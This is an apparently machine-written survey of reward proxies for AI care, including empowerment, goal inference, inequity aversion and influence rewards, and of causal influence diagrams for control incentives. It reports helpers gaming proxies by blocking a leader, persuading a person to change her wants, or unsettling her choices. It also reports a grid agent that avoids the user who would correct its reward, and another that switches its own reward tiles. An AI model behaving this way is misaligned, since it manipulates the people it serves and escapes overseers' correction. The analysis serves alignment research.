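# Control over the agent being helped as a shared cause of failure in proxies for care

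## What is a care proxy, and what could such proxies have in common?

A care proxy is a computable quantity that developers use to reward an AI system (the helper) in place of the actual good of the human or program it should benefit (the cared-for agent). Researchers have tried several, mostly in small simulated worlds: how many future states the cared-for agent can still reach, how well it attains the goals that the helper attributes to it, how evenly payoffs are distributed, and how much the helper affects what others do. Each of these often rises when one agent looks after another, but can also rise without any care.

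Most helpers of this kind learn by reinforcement learning, in which a program acts, receives a number called the reward, and adjusts itself to collect more reward over time. Its policy is the rule it ends up with, which assigns an action (or probabilities over several actions) to every situation. The learning process uses only the reward, whatever else the designers hope the policy will do.

So the other agent's welfare has to enter the reward somehow. Balogh (2026), in *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal*, proves that if a learner's objective is its own return, changing the labels that mark which outcomes harm somebody else has no effect on the sequence of internal settings it passes through or on its final behaviour. Balogh then adds welfare to the reward by hand, which is possible because the simulated world contains little more than a few thirsty people, clean or poisoned water,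 and a deadline. Bringing clean water in time scores 1, missing the deadline scores 0.2, and poisoning anyone scores 0.

Nobody can write such a table for a human life. *Learning Altruistic Behaviours in Reinforcement Learning without External Rewards* (Franzmeyer, Malinowski and Henriques, 2021) points out that people struggle to state their goals in full, and that these goals may be ambiguous or contradict one another. A care proxy is a way around that difficulty.

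### Care as the relief of stress

*Biology, Buddhism, and AI* (Doctor, Witkowski and colleagues, 2022) gives one of the more ambitious accounts of what a care proxy should stand for. It defines stress as the gap between an agent's current state and its optimal one, or more loosely between how things are and how the agent wants them to be. A bacterium short of sugar is under stress in this sense, and so is a person who has missed a train. The paper uses "stress" to translate the Sanskrit *duḥkha*, usually rendered "suffering". It defines care as concern for the relief of stress, and intelligence as the capacity to find that relief.

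An agent that relieves only its own stress works somewhat like a thermostat. Doctor and colleagues suggest that an agent could come to care for others if the sensors that measure its own condition came to measure other agents' conditions too, without any new machinery. Their model for the limiting case is the bodhisattva, a figure in Mahāyāna Buddhism who vows to attain awakening for the benefit of all sentient beings. They treat the vow as a design principle for AI because it extends without limit the range of states that a system works to change. They also connect the idea to machine learning, where a loss function measures how far a program's output is from the right one, and they liken negative reward to stress. One system could signal its stress to another, which could learn to act in ways that lower the signal.

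That is already the outline of a care proxy, with a reading of someone else's condition as the score. A simulation reported in *Empathic Coupling of Homeostatic States for Intrinsic Prosociality* (2024) gives the idea some support. Agents in the simulation had to eat to keep up their energy. An agent learned to fetch food and carry it back to a partner too weak to move when the partner's need contributed to its own drive, but it did not help when it could only perceive the partner's energy level. The coupled agent fed its partner rather indiscriminately, though, perhaps because it could not see how hungry the partner was.

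Low energy is an easy need to interpret, but stress as Doctor and colleagues define it can be harder, because the gap between what an agent wants and how the world is also closes when the agent lowers its wants to match the world. They raise a related problem with Māra, the demon of Buddhist scripture, who is driven solely to keep other beings from awakening and attends to everyone's state as closely as a bodhisattva does. They reply that Māra wants only to preserve things as they are, which takes less intelligence than endless transformation. This ranks Māra below the bodhisattva in intelligence, but a designer would still need to know how to write a reward on which Māra would score badly.

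Rousse (2026), in *Care, Human Enfeeblement, and the Existential Implications of AGI*, describes another way care differs from any measure of the person's present condition. Rousse draws on the psychologist Alison Gopnik to describe a good caregiver as someone who supports the other person's developing agency without aiming at a fixed outcome, and on the writer Brian Christian to add that caregivers often go against what the person wants at the moment. A child learning to walk is under considerable stress, and a parent who always picked the child up would relieve it. Stress relief is therefore decent evidence of care in many cases but poor evidence in others.

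Some researchers would rather not use an external score. In *Contemplative Wisdom for Superalignment*, Laukkonen, Inglis and colleagues (2025) adopt Doctor and colleagues' idea under the name "boundless care" and want to build it into how an AI system models the world. They found that asking the language model GPT-4o to reflect on this and three other Buddhist principles improved its results on a safety benchmark. Such a prompt relies on what the model has already learned from a great deal of human discussion of kindness, and a helper that learns from reward alone lacks that knowledge.

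### Four proxies

Empowerment is an agent's control over its own future, or roughly how much its actions determine where it ends up. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of two agents locked in separate rooms, one of whom has a key. The agent with the key has more empowerment, even if it never leaves. A helper rewarded for a person's empowerment does not need to know what that person wants, and developers now apply the idea to language models. *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* reports a study in which 18 participants preferred an assistant trained this way to a strong alternative 78% of the time.

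In goal inference, the helper tries to work out what the cared-for agent wants. It watches the agent's behaviour, uses inverse planning to infer which goals would make that behaviour sensible, and earns reward as those goals get closer to being met.

Inequity aversion comes from behavioural economics, where it helps explain why people reject unfair offers that would leave them better off. An inequity-averse helper receives its own payoff minus a penalty whenever others have more or less than it does. A helper that has more than others can therefore gain by letting them catch up.

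An influence reward gives the helper credit for having a causal effect on what other agents do. It looks the least like care of the four proxies, and researchers have used it mainly to get agents to coordinate. It is appealing as a proxy for care because the easiest way to affect a sensible partner is often to tell it something useful.

### Goodhart's law

A measure that becomes a target tends to stop tracking what it measured. This is Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who made the point about monetary policy in the 1970s. When nobody is trying to raise the measure, it moves with the thing it measures because the same circumstances affect both. A program that optimises the measure searches for the easiest way to raise it, which may have nothing to do with those circumstances. Sullberg, in *Engineering Compassion*, gives the everyday example of an AI system that trains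 on engagement and learns to flatter its users.

Franzmeyer and colleagues found a failure in a measure closely related to empowerment. The measure, which they call choice, reflects the variety of future states open to another agent, the leader. In one of their grid worlds, the leader wants an apple that lies in a dead end and can fetch it without help. Choice is low in the dead end because there are few onward moves. A helper that looked only a short way ahead but gave later rewards heavy weight learned to stand at the entrance and keep the leader out, which kept choice high but prevented the leader from getting the apple.

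Goodhart's law describes a tendency, and the same experiments include a case where the proxy worked. In a foraging game that two agents must play together, the leader's choice averaged 55.3% with a cooperative partner and 19.1% with one that moved at random, while the leader's reward was 94.3% and 4.0%, respectively. A helper trained on the leader's choice alone did about as well as one trained on the leader's actual reward. Goodhart's law does not explain why the proxy failed in the dead end but worked in the foraging game.

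### One cause or several

According to the shared-cause view, care proxies fail because each one measures care by the state of the agent being helped (its options, wants, payoffs or behaviour). Each proxy therefore rewards shaping, which is any action by the helper that changes that agent's beliefs, wants, abilities, behaviour or payoffs, whether or not the change benefits the agent. The helper in the dead end is a likely example, since it raised the leader's score by controlling where the leader could go.

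This view is best taken as a reconstruction, since nobody appears to have stated it for all four proxies. The nearest statement is in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024), which argues that common training methods wrongly treat preferences as fixed and so implicitly reward AI systems for influencing them. In the paper's example, Alice asks an assistant to help her eat well. The assistant, which is trained on her future satisfaction, learns that soothing her worries about health satisfies her more than encouraging good habits does. Alice ends up eating badly but is truly satisfied. The argument concerns objectives built on preferences, and extending it to empowerment, equality and influence needs its own evidence.

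The view comes in three strengths. The weak form holds only that every care proxy depends on something the helper can affect. This is nearly trivial, because if nothing the helper did could change the reward, every policy would score the same and there would be nothing to learn. That consequence is close to Balogh's theorem, although Balogh does not put it this way. The weak form is also true of objectives that work. Surgeons can affect the state of their patients, for example, and that is no objection to judging surgeons by how their patients do.

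The middle form holds that the helper can raise each proxy in ways that bypass the cared-for agent's good. This excludes any proxy that can't be raised that way, but it may not exclude much, because a determined critic can imagine a bypass for almost any measure. Even if a bypass exists, training may not find it. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) defines an incentive for a behaviour by whether the behaviour increases the reward the system receives during training, and stresses that this depends on the whole training setup as well as the objective. All of Franzmeyer and colleagues' helpers could block the dead end, but those that looked far enough ahead and gave later rewards enough weight kept out of the leader's way.

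According to the strong form, the failures would vanish if someone closed those routes. *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (2021) provides a model for testing this, using programs that choose what media to show people. It compares the policy a program learned with the policy the same learning process would have produced if recommendations had no effect on users' later preferences. If the two policies ever choose differently, the program is exploiting its power over the user. In principle, one could test other care proxies in a similar way, by training the helper with those routes closed and checking whether the cared-for agent still fares badly. If it does, the strong form is false for that proxy.

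Closing a route requires cutting the helper's effect, because removing its incentive may not be enough. According to *Incentives for Responsiveness, Instrumental Control and Impact* (2020), a helper has an incentive to control someone's opinions only if it can affect those opinions and its score depends on them. A designer can therefore remove the incentive by changing the score. But *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (2022) warns that a helper might still systematically push some delicate states in one direction without an incentive to do so. Changing the score would not prevent such harm, and the harm would count against any version of the shared-cause view that blames rewards alone.

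On the rival, proxy-specific view, each care proxy fails for its own reasons. Empowerment counts the agent's options whether or not the agent wants them. Goal inference may pick the wrong goal, because many goals fit the same behaviour. Inequity aversion penalises only differences, so it gives no penalty when everyone is equally badly off. An influence reward has no term for anyone's good. Several of these defects would remain in a helper that could not manipulate anyone. For example, a helper that guesses wrongly about what a person wants can do harm without changing the person.

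No one states this view as a general thesis either, but it is implicit in how researchers diagnose failures. Franzmeyer and colleagues attribute the blocked corridor to hyperparameters, the settings a designer fixes before training, and report that a longer look-ahead with enough weight on later rewards prevents it. When they tested an older empowerment method, the helper blocked the corridor with a look-ahead of 3 or 12 steps but not with 1. They suspect that the method's practical estimate mixes in the helper's own empowerment. Two closely related proxies thus produced the same bad behaviour under different settings. A defender of the shared cause can reply that the settings only determine when blocking raises the score, and that blocking raises it because the score depends on where the leader can go.

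Yang and colleagues compared two proxies more directly, in randomly generated grid worlds with a user, an assistant that learned to help the user, and a bystander about whom the assistant had no instructions. When the assistant could move any obstacle and also freeze the bystander for three steps, goal inference reduced the bystander's control over its future in 96% of layouts, and empowerment did so in 27%. They hypothesize that goal inference treated the bystander's movements as noise to suppress, whereas empowerment already assumed that the bystander moved at random. When the assistant had to push or pull boxes from an adjacent square, the two objectives did not differ significantly. The choice of proxy can therefore matter a great deal even when the opportunities for harm are the same. The result is weaker evidence about why proxies fail the agent they are meant to help, because the agent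 harmed here was a third party whose state did not enter the score.

There could also be a general cause other than shaping. Mitelut, Smith and Vamplew (2023), in *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency*, argue that the danger comes from systems that do what people intend. If they are right, a helper could reduce someone's agency even while correctly reading and serving that person's wishes, so a faulty proxy would not be the cause.

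## Why would a helper shape the agent it is scored on?

A helper can gain by shaping the agent it is helping when its actions change that agent in a way that raises the helper's own reward. Researchers study such gains with causal influence diagrams, which map the paths from an agent's choice to its reward. They can use a diagram to prove that an agent has nothing to gain from controlling some part of the world.

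### Causal influence diagrams

In a causal influence diagram, each node stands for a variable. A square node is a decision the agent makes, and a diamond is a utility, which the agent tries to maximize. Round nodes are all the other variables, such as the state of the world or of another person. An arrow into a round node or a diamond means that the first variable can directly affect the second, while an arrow into a square means that the agent knows the first variable's value when it decides. The arrows never form a loop.

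*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) describes a mouse on the middle of three squares. The mouse decides to go left or right, but because of ice, it ends up on the side it chose with probability 0.75 and on the other side with probability 0.25. Cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and on the left with probability 0.1, and the mouse gets a utility of 1 if it reaches the cheese. The diagram is a single chain, decision → position → utility. A mouse that decides to go right gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7, and one that decides to go left gets it with probability 0.3.

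The chain contains no numbers, so a modeller has to add them by specifying how each variable depends on the ones that point to it. The agent then chooses a policy, which is optimal if no other policy has a higher expected utility.

One could also draw the cheese's location as a round node with an arrow into utility. The mouse would do better if it could move the cheese, but no arrow leads from its decision to the location. An instrumental control incentive requires that the mouse can control a variable and that the variable affects its utility. The mouse's own position meets both conditions.

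### The control incentive criterion

An agent has an instrumental control incentive on a variable X if its influence on X affects its utility. *Incentives from a causal perspective*, by Everitt, Fox and colleagues, explains the formal definition by imagining two copies of the agent's decision. One affects the world only through X, and the other affects it in every other way. There is a control incentive on X if the first copy influences the agent's utility.

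Let X_d be the value X would take if the agent chose d, and let U(X_d) be the utility when X takes that value but the agent otherwise follows its policy. The agent has a control incentive on X if E[U(X_d)] ≠ E[U] under every optimal policy, given what the agent knows when it decides. The optimal mouse goes right and expects 0.7. If it went right but ended up in the position it would have reached by going left, it would expect 0.3, so it has a control incentive on its position.

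Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021) prove in *Agent Incentives* that a diagram with a single decision admits an instrumental control incentive on X if and only if it contains a directed path from the decision through X to a utility node. Checking this criterion requires no numbers.

The proof first shows that there is no incentive without a path from the decision through X to utility. If the decision cannot affect X, then X_d equals X. If X cannot affect utility, then replacing X with X_d does not change utility. Either way, the two expectations are equal. For any diagram that has such a path, the proof then constructs a case with an incentive. The decision is 0 or 1, each variable on the path copies the one before it, and all other variables are 0. The best decision is 1, which gives a utility of 1. If X is given the value it would have had under decision 0, the later variables on the path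 are also 0, and utility falls to 0.

As the constructed case shows, a diagram admits an incentive if at least one way of filling in the numbers produces it, though other ways may not. An arrow means only that one variable *can* depend on another. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019) therefore warn in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* that a diagram can establish the absence of an incentive but never its presence. Carey (2024) adds in *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models* that nobody has yet established how often the incentive exists when the diagram allows it, and that the diagram doesn't show how strong the incentive is.

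*Agent Incentives* applies the criterion to a program that chooses which posts to show a user and earns reward for clicks. The posts affect the user's opinions, which affect the clicks, so the diagram admits a control incentive on those opinions. The program might, for example, get more clicks by stirring up strong emotions, because an emotional user's clicks may be easier to predict. The user's earlier opinions also affect the clicks, but the program has no control incentive on them because it cannot change them.

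### What the criterion leaves open about trained systems

The criterion concerns optimal policies, and a trained helper may be far from optimal. It may not even be an agent as Kenton and colleagues define one, which is something that would change its policy if its actions began to have different effects. If someone rebuilt a heater so that it cooled the room, the thermostat would keep switching it as before, so the thermostat is not an agent by this definition. Neither, generally, is a trained policy, since it stays fixed until someone retrains it. The training process does adapt, and they count it as the agent. On their account, it is more accurate to attribute a control incentive to the training than to the finished helper.

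The answer also depends on how the modeller draws the diagram. Carey describes a program that learns to estimate the reward each action will bring and takes the action with the highest estimate. If the utility node is the reward, a path runs through the future state of the world, and the diagram admits a control incentive on that state. There is no such path, and so no incentive, if the utility node is the estimate. The choice of diagram changes neither the physical program nor any harm it does.

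Most helpers act many times, but the criterion covers one decision. One option is to treat the whole policy as a single decision, but the analysis then cannot show which action an incentive belongs to. *MONA* (2025) instead examines one action at a time and proves that when an ordinary reinforcement learner takes an action, it has a control incentive on every state and reward from then until the end of the task. If the environment contains a person, those states include her later states.

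Incentives on one action can depend on the others, though. In Carey's example, a program has to open a lock whose combination is 9, 9. It has a control incentive on the second digit if it sets the first correctly, but not if it sets the first to 8, because then nothing it does with the second will open the lock. Similarly, making someone easier to influence may bring a helper no reward unless its later actions take advantage of the change.

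### An example: persuading someone to want something else

In the diagram for a care proxy, the helper's action affects the cared-for agent's state, and that state determines the score. Every care proxy that the helper can affect therefore admits a control incentive on the state it measures, which is the weak form of the shared-cause view.

A hypothetical case with arbitrary numbers shows how such an incentive can lead to harm. A woman wants A. She has a 0.4 chance of getting it on her own if the helper waits, and a 0.6 chance if it helps her. The helper can also persuade her to want B, which is easier to get. She then gives up on A and gets B with probability 0.95. The helper scores 1 if she gets what she wants and 0 otherwise, but its designer has to decide whether that means what she wanted at the start or what she wants at the end.

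| Helper's action | Chance that she gets A | Average score, by the want she ends with | Average score, by the want she began with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Help | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Persuade | 0 | 0.95 | 0 |

If the final want counts, the best action is to persuade her. If the original want counts, the best action is to help her.

The diagram shows only that a control incentive on her final want is possible, but with these numbers the helper has one. Suppose persuasion affects her chances only by changing what she wants. If the helper spent its time on persuasion but her want stayed at A, she would pursue A unaided, and the score would average 0.4 instead of 0.95. The gain from persuading her therefore comes entirely from changing her want.

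Persuasion can score higher on average than helping even if it often fails. If it works with probability p and otherwise leaves her pursuing A alone, the average score is 0.95p + 0.4(1 − p), which exceeds the 0.6 from helping when p is above about 0.36.

Scoring by the original want removes the reward for talking her into B but leaves some incentive to control what she wants. She is more likely to get A if she keeps wanting it, because she will keep trying, so the helper can still affect its score by influencing what she wants. If she might otherwise change her mind for good reasons of her own, the helper could gain by preventing it.

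Everitt and colleagues describe a similar effect on an agent's own goals in their work on reward tampering. Their agent moves around a grid and pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. Its designers want diamonds, but its reward function favours rocks until the agent visits a user, who corrects the function. One version of the agent judges the future by its current reward function and accounts for how a correction would change its later behaviour. Its optimal policy is to avoid the user and keep collecting rocks.

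### Why the incentive alone is not the fault

The main difficulty for the shared-cause view is that good objectives also create control incentives, as the case of surgeons and their patients suggests. Even if a designer rewarded the helper according to a perfect measure of the woman's good, a path would still run from the helper's actions through her state to the score, so the diagram would still admit a control incentive on her state.

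Even a rule that protects someone can create the incentive. Carey considers a designer who penalises a recommender for moving users' opinions away from where they would otherwise have been. Because the opinions affect the score, the program has a control incentive on them and will try to keep them close to that baseline. This may be what the designer wants if, for instance, political content creators are drawing users towards extremism, since the penalty gives the program an incentive to suppress their material.

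*Agent Incentives* proposes rewarding the recommender for the clicks that a separate model predicts from the user's original preferences. This removes the incentive to change the user's opinions but deliberately keeps an incentive to control the predicted clicks, so that the recommender still delivers posts people want to see.

So a defender of the shared-cause view has to identify a kind of control over the cared-for agent that care proxies reward but a good objective would not.

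### Three routes to a higher score

Everitt and colleagues distinguish between earning reward by changing the world as the designers intended and earning it by tampering, either with the reward function or with the information it receives about the world. In their examples the reward function is typically a computer program, but in a care proxy part of it may be inside the person, since her wants can determine which outcomes count as success. Extending the distinction to people, which goes beyond what Everitt and colleagues propose, gives a helper three ways to raise its score.

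One way for a helper to raise its score is to make the person better off. Helping the woman get A does this if A is good for her.

The helper can also raise its score without improving the agent's life. If the score comes from a satisfaction questionnaire, the helper might coax her into giving higher marks.

The remaining route is to change the standard for judging outcomes, as the helper does when it persuades her to want B. The measurement is accurate in that case, because she really does want B at the end and usually gets it. A starker example is the grid world, where two tiles control how much reward the agent gets for rocks and for diamonds, and the agent can switch each value between −1 and +1 by stepping on the tile. An ordinary reinforcement learner that behaves optimally sets both values to +1 and then collects both rocks and diamonds.

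The control incentive criterion treats these routes alike because each runs from the helper's action through the person to the score. Distinguishing them requires a view of what her good is. If her good is just having whatever she wants at the time, then persuasion improves her prospects from 0.6 to 0.95, and the helper has done nothing wrong. Anyone who calls the result a failure is assuming that her original want still matters after she has lost it.

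Even under that assumption, a person's wants can change without anything being wrong. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) treats preference change as natural and focuses on large or rapid shifts driven by an AI system, especially those that leave the person worse off. It compares the person's preferences with how those preferences would have developed under a baseline policy, and proposes limits on each shift and on the total. If waiting is the baseline in the example, her want would have stayed at A, so the helper caused the whole shift to B. A formal model of changing goals allows such comparisons over many steps.

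### The no-shaping test and the exact-measure test

Two tests can help locate the fault when a helper serves someone badly. The *no-shaping test* checks whether the failure would remain if the helper could not shape the cared-for agent. The *exact-measure test* checks whether it would remain if the measured state were the agent's true state. Applying either test means changing only that one aspect of the setup, finding the helper's best policy again (or retraining it), and seeing how the cared-for agent fares. This report introduces both tests to compare care proxies, although the no-shaping test follows the same idea as the earlier check for user tampering.

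In the example, the failure is that the woman loses her chance of getting A. In the no-shaping test, she keeps wanting A whatever the helper does. Persuasion now scores 0.4, the same as waiting, while helping scores 0.6, so the helper helps her and the failure disappears. The exact-measure test scores the helper on a perfect reading of what she wants at the end and whether she has it. Persuasion still scores 0.95 and the failure remains, so measurement error is not the cause.

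Whether it would help to use an exact measure, or to prevent the helper from influencing her, depends on the kind of failure. If the helper leaves her want alone but coaxes her into reporting that she is satisfied, either change would remove the failure. If the helper instead misreads her and works to bring about B while she still wants A, she loses out although nobody has changed her mind, and only the exact measure would help. If the score correctly records that she got A but leaves out her health, which the effort ruined, neither change would help, because her health is also part of her good.

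A failure that disappears under the no-shaping test is evidence for the shared-cause view, and one that remains is evidence against it. But the result depends on what the test holds fixed. Shaping includes changes to a person's abilities and payoffs, and helping her get A also changes those. If her entire state were fixed, every action would score the same, and the failure would disappear only because the helper could no longer do anything for her. The test is informative when it fixes one part of her state, such as her wants, and lets the helper change the rest.

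It also requires a value at which to fix that part. In a simulation, the experimenter can set one. For a real person, the natural choice is what she would have wanted without the helper's influence, but nobody can observe that. Carey notes that researchers can infer such preferences from a user's behaviour over time, but only by making further assumptions.

The no-shaping test can show that a failure would not have happened without shaping, but something else may have been just as necessary. In the example, the designer's decision to score the final want was also necessary. If the woman's original want had counted, the helper would have helped her even though it could still change her mind. The test therefore doesn't show whether to blame the helper's power over the woman or the scoring rule, since changing either would have prevented the failure.

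## Does maximising someone's empowerment reward control over them?

Whether an empowerment objective rewards control over the person being helped depends on how the designer measures empowerment. A helper gains nothing by changing what she wants if the score measures how much she *could* affect the future. But if it measures how much her actual choices affect the future, the helper can raise it by making those choices less predictable. Both scores reward the helper for controlling which options she has, even options she doesn't care about.

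### Empowerment as channel capacity

Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv proposed a measure of control that would apply to any animal or machine in *Empowerment* (2005). They noticed that sugar near a bacterium, money in a bank account and a wide choice of moves in the board game Othello all let an agent do more. Counting the agent's actions isn't enough to measure this, since several actions may have the same result and one action may have several possible results. They therefore used information theory to treat the world as a communication channel, where the agent sends a signal by acting and its sensors later pick up the effects.

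The *mutual information* between two variables is the amount that one reveals about the other on average, in bits. For an action A and a later sensor state S, it is

I(A; S) = Σ p(a) p(s|a) log₂ [p(s|a) / p(s)],

where p(a) is the probability that the agent takes action a, p(s|a) is the probability that state s follows, and p(s) is the overall probability of s. If every action leads to the same state, p(s|a) equals p(s), so the logarithm and the information are both 0. The *capacity* of the channel is the highest value that I(A; S) can reach under any choice of p(a), and Klyubin and colleagues define empowerment as this capacity. To look n steps ahead, they let A stand for a sequence of n actions and S for the sensor state at the end of it.

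When each action has only one possible result, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of distinguishable results, so two results give 1 bit and four give 2 bits.

Capacity depends on what would follow each action, but not on how often the agent takes it or whether the results are worth having. Klyubin and colleagues imagine an animal that lives in total darkness and can produce a flash that it can see. The flash adds to the animal's empowerment even if it is useless.

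### Rewarding a helper for someone's options

*AvE* (Du, Tiomkin and colleagues, 2020) makes a person's empowerment part of a helper's objective. The reward is R + c × E, where R covers general requirements such as avoiding collisions, E is the person's empowerment, and c is a weight the designer chooses. In the paper's example, a robot controls four doors. Door A is too small for the person, and doors C and D lead to the same place. A robot that guesses where the person wants to go may open the wrong door. Opening B and C gives the person 1 bit of empowerment, and also opening A and D would add nothing.

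One test of the idea used a grid where heavy blocks trapped a simulated person and only the helper could move the blocks. The helper estimated empowerment by sampling 1,000 sequences of moves and taking the logarithm of the number of distinct end states. When the person was boxed in at the centre, this helper succeeded in all 100 trials, and the person took 4.8 steps on average to reach the goal. A helper that inferred the person's goal also succeeded every time if it had two candidate goals and one was right, and the person needed only 2.57 steps on average. Its success rate fell to 55% when the true goal was missing from the candidates, and to 50% when every square was a candidate. It failed by moving a block onto the goal. The person then waited beside the block, so the helper learned nothing more about where the goal was.

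Calculating empowerment directly is slow, so Du and colleagues instead used the variance of simulated end states in their work with real people. They tried this in Lunar Lander, a game in which players use thrusters to land a spacecraft. The helper learned to keep the craft stable, and players succeeded more often.

When the person was trapped in a corner of the grid, the substitute succeeded in 99% of trials and the direct calculation in 100%. The substitute occasionally failed because a poor estimate of empowerment led the helper to block the goal. This failure therefore disappears under the exact-measure test. It would also disappear if the helper could not cover the goal, so it does not favour either view of why proxies fail.

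### Effective empowerment

Finding the capacity requires searching over everything a person might do, which is impractical outside small environments. Many researchers therefore use *effective empowerment*, the same mutual information under the person's actual behaviour. A helper can estimate it by observing her.

The measures of choice that Franzmeyer and colleagues tried are closely related, since each depends on the policy the leader actually follows. Discrete choice is the number of states the leader might reach in n steps. Entropic choice is the entropy of the leader's state after n steps, which is high when many states are about equally likely. When the result of every action is certain, entropic choice equals effective empowerment. Immediate choice looks only one step ahead and is the entropy of the leader's policy. A helper that maximises immediate choice is rewarded for getting the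 leader into situations where the leader's next move is hard to predict.

In *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024) developed a way to maximise effective empowerment in larger settings. They measure how much information the human's current action carries about the state at a random later time, and sum this over the interaction, with less weight on later steps. To estimate it, they train one model to predict future states from the current state and both agents' actions, and another to predict them without the human's action. The helper's reward is the difference between the two predictions, which indicates how much the human's action mattered.

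They tested the method in Overcooked, a cooperative cooking game, with a simulated cook trained by imitation. In a cramped kitchen, the cook and helper together scored 91.33 with the new method, 69.26 when the helper acted at random, 39.24 when it inferred the cook's reward, and 5.13 when it used Du and colleagues' method.

Myers and colleagues also proved a link between a person's effective empowerment, E, and the average reward that she collects, J:

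√E ≤ (β/e) J, or equivalently J ≥ (e/β) √E.

Here e is about 2.718, and β measures how reliably she chooses better actions over worse ones. Quadrupling effective empowerment doubles the lower limit on J, although J itself may not change.

The proof assumes that the person is Boltzmann-rational, meaning that the probability of an action rises exponentially with its value to her. It also assumes that every state has some chance of occurring and that the measure covers a long enough horizon. A more demanding assumption, called skill coverage, is that her rewards are drawn uniformly from all the ways of dividing value among the states. J is therefore an average over people with every possible set of wants, and the bound gives no guarantee for any particular person. The proof also treats the distribution of wants as fixed, so it does not cover a helper that changes them.

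### An example with four doors

A hypothetical example shows what a helper could gain by changing someone's wants. A woman faces four open doors that lead to four different places. She goes through her favourite 97% of the time and through each of the others 1% of the time. The capacity is log₂ 4 = 2 bits. Since each door leads somewhere different, her effective empowerment is the entropy of her choices:

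−0.97 log₂ 0.97 − 3 × 0.01 log₂ 0.01 ≈ 0.24 bits.

The table shows how several actions by the helper would affect the two scores, assuming she has one favourite door and no preference among the others.

| Helper's action | Capacity (bits) | Effective empowerment (bits) | Chance she takes her original favourite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave her alone | 2 | 0.24 | 97% |
| Make her less sure, so she takes each other door 10% of the time | 2 | 1.36 | 70% |
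| Persuade her that all four doors are equally good | 2 | 2 | 25% |
| Lock her favourite | 1.58 | 1.58 | 0% |
| Lock her favourite and open two new doors | 2.32 | 2.32 | 0% |
| Lock the other three doors | 0 | 0 | 100% |

Persuading her that the doors are equally good raises her effective empowerment from 0.24 to 2 bits. It gives her no new opportunities, and she reaches the place she originally wanted about a quarter as often. The gain disappears under the no-shaping test if her preferences stay fixed, but it remains under the exact-measure test because both figures are correct. This is fairly good evidence for the shared-cause view. However, scoring by capacity would also remove the gain, even though the helper could still persuade her, so the choice of measure is at least part of the cause.

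The experiments described so far do not show whether a helper would learn to do this. Franzmeyer and colleagues assume a leader whose policy was trained in advance, as was the simulated cook in Overcooked. A helper could lead either of them into situations where their choices varied more, but could not persuade them of anything. Making someone less certain is also not always harmful. If the woman did not know where the other doors led, she might be glad to find out, and her effective empowerment could rise in the same way.

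Locking her favourite door raises effective empowerment because her choice among the other three is hard to predict. It lowers capacity, but a helper scored on capacity can more than make up the loss by opening two doors she has no particular use for. Neither gain requires any change in what she wants, so a no-shaping test that fixes only her wants would not rule out either. If the test also fixes which doors are open, the gains disappear, but the helper can no longer do anything useful. Measuring the scores exactly would not remove the gains. The better explanation is that both scores give the door she wants no more weight than any other. The helper that blocked the dead end in Franzmeyer and colleagues' grid world benefited from the same defect, since its score gave the apple's location no special weight.

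Locking the three doors she rarely uses reduces both scores to zero, although she loses very little. Myers and colleagues acknowledge a similar problem. A family that decides to have a child then has fewer options for holidays, so a helper that maximised the family's empowerment might obstruct the decision, even without changing what the family wanted. Myers and colleagues also warn that a helper able to restrict its own observations might do so to raise its score. An exact measure would prevent this, but stopping the helper from shaping the person would not.

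### Coding assistants that leave decisions to the programmer

*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* applies effective empowerment to assistants that suggest code while a programmer types. Predictable code carries little information about how the program will turn out, so a programmer gives up little influence by letting the assistant write it. The method aims to train the assistant to write the predictable parts and stop when it reaches a real decision.

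The method needs only existing text. It cuts each text at a random point, and a language model estimates the probability of what comes next. The method then selects the longest continuation whose probability stays above 2^−η, where η is a threshold, and trains the assistant to produce it. The justification is that the next piece of text cannot carry more information about the future than its own entropy. Low entropy therefore implies low effective empowerment. The converse does not hold, since a programmer's choice of variable name may be hard to predict but make no difference to what the program does.

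The training data consisted of 4,138 programming problems, each with a language model's attempted solution. In tests on 554 other problems, with a language model in the programmer's role, one of the assistants trained this way had more than twice the success rate of the strongest alternative.

In the study with 18 people, each participant worked on one of two Python problems. They spent 25 minutes alone, then 15 minutes with each of two assistants in random order. The comparison assistant was the same model without the extra training, and its suggestions could be at most 20 tokens (words or parts of words).

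| Measure | Trained for empowerment | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Suggestions per person | about 208 | about 333 |
| Average length of a suggestion | 43.6 characters | 82.2 characters |
| Share of suggestions accepted | 8.08% | 6.18% |
| Characters later deleted per accepted suggestion | 9.56 | 12.91 |

Participants also judged the empowerment-trained assistant's suggestions more relevant 61% of the time, but this difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.24). They may have preferred this assistant overall partly because it made fewer and shorter suggestions.

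This assistant learned from fixed texts, so nothing it wrote during training could affect what a programmer wrote next, and the training could not have rewarded it for shaping programmers. The method therefore meets the condition of the no-shaping test, and the assistant was useful. An assistant that learned from live programmers' reactions could gain by making them less predictable. The study did not include such an assistant, so it does not show whether learning from fixed texts prevented a failure.

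### When more options do no good

Scoring by capacity avoids the incentive to unsettle people, but having more options does not always benefit them. *The Geometry of Empowerment* (Ji, Levine and colleagues, 2026) examines when high capacity helps an agent adapt to a task it learns about later. The paper compares such an agent to a hiker who stays on a mountain peak, from which many trails lead down.

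They prove that in a world with separate, countable states, high empowerment guarantees some ability to adapt if the rewards come from an isotropic distribution (roughly, one that does not favour some outcomes over others). If the distribution favours some outcomes, a highly empowered state may provide no ability to adapt. In worlds with continuous states, empowerment can be unlimited while the benefit is arbitrarily small. For instance, someone who can put a cup down at any of a million distinguishable points within a square millimetre has about 20 bits of empowerment, but she is unlikely to care which point she chooses.

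People are not equally likely to want every possible outcome, so the guarantee does not apply to a helper serving real people. The failures that Ji and colleagues identify can occur even when the helper leaves the person unchanged and measures her capacity perfectly, so they would remain under both tests. This is evidence for the proxy-specific view.

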